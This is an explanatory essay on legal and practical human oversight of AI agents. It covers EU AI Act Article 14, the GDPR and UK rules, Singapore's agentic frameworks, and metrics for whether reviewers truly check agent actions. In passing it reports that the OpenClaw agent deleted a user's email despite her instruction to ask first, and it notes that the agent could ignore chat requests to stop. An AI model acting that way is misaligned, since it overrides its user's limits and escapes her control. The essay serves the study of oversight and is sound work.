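The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the provisions on human oversight as they stood on 27 July 2026. Its five paragraphs require the following:

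1. The *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.
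4. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.
5. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

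*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy. A provider applying paragraph 3 therefore has to decide whether a more autonomous agent needs more approvals, or fewer approvals and tighter limits.

The clause on automation bias is weak, because it only requires providers to enable people to remain aware of the bias. Explicit instructions didn't stop Volvo's test drivers from crashing, and knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful. A warning in the manual might satisfy this clause, but it wouldn't prove that people can oversee the system effectively, as paragraph 1 requires.

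The power to override applies "in any particular situation", so a provider can't reserve it for emergencies. The stop procedure has to leave the system in a safe state, which may take more than cutting the power. A chat message asking an agent to stop, like those Summer Yue sent from her phone, probably wouldn't count as a stop procedure, since the agent can ignore it.

The two-person rule is the only part of Article 14 that requires approval of each decision. It helps most if the two people judge independently. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm 9% when they judge independently, but 30% when the second simply follows the first. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary delay, and it may be enough for the system to log each confirmation. Two confirmations logged a second apart would suggest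 that the second person hadn't checked the match.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no response time. The EU's trading rules require alerts within five seconds, and the UN rule for level 3 cars normally gives drivers at least ten seconds, but each of those rules covers one kind of system. Article 14 covers systems as different as hiring software and water valve controls, so a single figure would make little sense. Each provider has to work out a time for its own system, and regulators have no set figure to check it against.

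Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### One second to prevent harm

Suppose an agent manages a town's water network and can open a valve from a reserve tank into the mains. If the tank's water is contaminated, a second of flow does irreversible harm.

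A one-second veto window wouldn't be effective oversight, because an operator would barely have time to press the button, let alone judge the request. A stop button could prevent only later openings, and the power to reverse the output would be useless.

The kind of oversight that would be effective depends on whether opening the valve can wait. An opening for routine maintenance can wait an hour. Although the harm becomes irreversible a second after the valve opens, the valve can stay shut until someone has read the test results. The valve's own controller should enforce this so that the agent can't skip it. A provider that could easily have included this check but offered a one-second veto instead would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective.

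But if a main has burst and a hospital is about to lose its water, the valve may have to open before anyone can approve it. In that case nobody, however well trained, can oversee the individual action. An engineer can still set conditions beforehand, for example that the valve opens only if two separate sensors show clean water. She can also suspend the agent's permission when a sensor fails and stop the agent after one bad opening.

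Lawyers could dispute whether limits set in advance satisfy Article 14. An engineer who only sets conditions can't override the output "in any particular situation". But the powers in paragraph 4 apply only as appropriate and proportionate, and paragraph 3 accepts measures that the provider builds in. Advance limits can probably count as oversight if they make the remaining risk acceptable, which Article 9 requires anyway. If they don't, giving a person a button to press won't make the risk acceptable, and the provider shouldn't sell the agent for that task.

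Hsu and colleagues make a similar point about banks. They think an agent that acts without approvals but has a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback.

### Later dates and a draft standard

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't change the wording of Article 14.

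A European standard on human oversight should add technical detail. Germany's standards institute, DIN, has issued the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its part on risk management has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters seem to expect providers to analyse how quickly someone must react and to plan for cases where nobody can. Separate clauses cover continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, retrospective review and testing for automation bias. Such testing sounds more demanding than awareness of the bias.

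DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the wording may still change. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice for the same draft, describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. A standard that broad is unlikely to set a single reaction time for all of them.

Companies don't have to follow such a standard, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to SIST's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), which covers a related standard. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026, but it wouldn't create that presumption by itself.

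### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people's ability to oversee a system, while data protection law is concerned with whether a person really took part in a decision about someone.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

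A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In 2018 guidelines, EU data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to block drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent that only "recommends" rejecting someone could therefore legally be making the decision.

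A recruiter who approves 200 of an agent's rejections an hour spends 18 seconds on each. A 400-word CV takes about 100 seconds to read, so she can't be considering all the relevant data. The GDPR sets no minimum review time, but a log of her response times would be good evidence that the decisions were in fact automated.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The new law is more permissive than the EU's, since organisations can generally automate significant decisions unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

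When someone exercises these rights after a decision, the GDPR normally gives the organisation one month to respond, and up to two more in complex cases. That may be soon enough to correct a refused loan, but not if the applicant has lost the house by then.

A company may have to comply with both laws. An overseer who watches a hiring agent's overall pattern of rejections, and can stop the agent, might satisfy Article 14. But if nobody meaningfully considers each application, the rejections are still solely automated under data protection law.

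### Checkpoints in Singapore's frameworks

Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits the user has set. Opening the water valve would need approval because it is both high-stakes and irreversible.

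IMDA has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's email. IMDA recommends running kill switches and other critical safeguards separately from the agent, where the agent can't tamper with them, a protection that Yue's instruction to ask first lacked.

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with industry partners. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and risk thresholds before an action runs. A "disposition engine" determines what happens to the action, and the system keeps a log that reveals any tampering.

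SAFR also covers escalation to a person, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB. Software can keep up with an agent, so people handle the exceptions. A bank that adopts the model still needs enough staff to answer escalated requests and someone to update the limits. When Pan asked a senior banker if those limits could adjust themselves while an agent was working, the banker had no ready answer and said the matter needed more study.

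Neither Singaporean framework is binding. IMDA's is voluntary, and MAS published SAFR as an information paper. US banks have even less guidance on agents. Their regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk management practices, as Hsu and colleagues note.

| | Legal force | Checkpoints | Escalation to a person | Timing |
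|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people confirm certain biometric matches | Overseers must be able to intervene and stop the system | No general response time |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Meaningful human involvement, unless an exception applies | The affected person can usually demand it | Normally one month to respond to a request |
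| UK data protection law | Binding | No approval needed for most automated decisions | The affected person can demand it | No time limit for approving a decision |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and at limits set by the user | At the same checkpoints | No general response time |
| MAS's SAFR | Guidance | Software checks the action | For actions that need human review | Checks take place before the action runs |

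### Ben Green's objection

Rules that require human oversight to prevent harm assume that people can oversee effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people usually can't. People follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations don't reliably help.

Green also argues that the policies themselves cause harm. The promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm fails, officials and vendors can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

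He would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. A public employer with a hiring agent, for instance, would need to test whether its recruiters notice when the agent rejects good applicants.

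Green's evidence predates today's agents, but the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment supports his doubts about people's abilities. A better display can help, however. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the best display as with the worst.

The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the promise of oversight. The claim is plausible for the EU's AI Act, which makes human oversight one of the conditions for selling a high-risk system. A nominal overseer could help a dangerous product qualify unless someone tests whether that person can do the job.

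In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several roles for human reviewers besides correcting errors, including taking responsibility, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and deliberately slowing the process. A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful in one of these roles.

Appeals are the strongest example. If an algorithm stops someone's benefits, that person can submit a document the algorithm never had. The official who hears the appeal can then find mistakes that a reviewer with only the algorithm's data would miss. A series of successful appeals can also lead the agency to correct the software. But many people with a good case never appeal, and some harms can't be reversed on appeal the way a stopped payment can, such as contaminated water reaching people's homes.

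Accountability is a weaker reply. The Business Times article accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. But holding the reviewer accountable is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise she is in much the same position as the Patriot tactical director.

Green's burden of proof could leave people with an existing process that is worse than a weakly overseen algorithm while the agency gathers evidence. An agency could shorten this delay by running the algorithm alongside its staff before letting it affect anyone. The other purposes of oversight are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that approval prevents harm, so anyone who makes that claim still has to test it.

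### What to measure

Regulators must choose between testing human oversight with checklists and testing it with experiments. Checklists are cheaper but can lead regulators to approve oversight that doesn't work, while experiments depend on the setting. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies this trade-off as a central difficulty in enforcing rules such as Article 14.

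In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose that banks collect the evidence in an *Agent Reliability Profile*, a record of what a particular agent may do and how well the bank has shown that it stays within those limits. The profile grades autonomy from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

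The bank can't claim T2 just because its software has an "approve" button. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3. The profile uses several measures to distinguish reflex from review, and each could mislead on its own.

*Approval latency* can reveal decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the request. A long latency is much weaker evidence that she read it, because it includes the time before she opened the request, as in Yu and colleagues' study of code review. The bank should also record the time from opening to answering, though this can be long because she took a phone call, or short because she knows the supplier well.

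The *edit rate*, or how often a reviewer changes what the agent proposes, is often better evidence of attention. A reviewer who corrects an account number has evidently looked at it. But a high rate may only reflect minor fixes, such as to punctuation, and the rate should fall as the agent improves. It is also always zero when reviewers can only approve or refuse.

The *rejection rate* measures how often a reviewer refuses requests, but not whether she refuses the right ones. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and each rejects 20. If the first rejects all the harmful requests and the second rejects only harmless ones, both have a rejection rate of 2%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero.

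Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that the screen showed the specific resource and the consequence of the action. Without that information, the reviewer may have had no chance of judging correctly, though she may still have ignored it if it was shown.

A second person can re-examine a sample of past decisions, but this can uncover mistakes only if the sample contains some. If one approved request in 2,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has only a 22% chance of including a harmful one, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the first reviewer's approvals are sound. The second person may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

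Planted errors measure the catch rate most directly. The bank inserts a proposal it knows is wrong, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, and blocks it automatically if the reviewer approves it. The bank needs to plant a fair number of errors to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, her measured catch rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise, but it also makes errors more common than in the reviewer's normal work. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is harmful, and the bank plants one error in every 50 requests. The reviewer then sees about 20 planted errors for each real one. This may usefully keep her alert, but her results would then overstate the catch rate of a team that never faces such tests. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Hsu and colleagues list as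 an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

For T3 agents, the bank would measure how well the agent hands over to a person by recording whether it asked for help at the right moments, how soon someone acknowledged the request, how soon that person was in competent control, and what the agent did in the meantime. Recording acknowledgement and competent control separately avoids a weakness of the driving experiments, which timed only the driver's first input.

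Nobody has established which values of these measures show careful review, and the right minimum probably differs between fields. Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff. Punishment would also make the data less reliable, since a reviewer who knows her manager counts quick approvals can leave every request open for 30 seconds before clicking to approve it.

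A good result is also temporary, since the sample profiles in the draft expire after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or the controls change. If reviewers have started approving by reflex, the bank may be able to restore a T2 rating by requiring them to engage closely at specific hazards. Otherwise it must treat the agent as T3 and show that somebody can take over in time.
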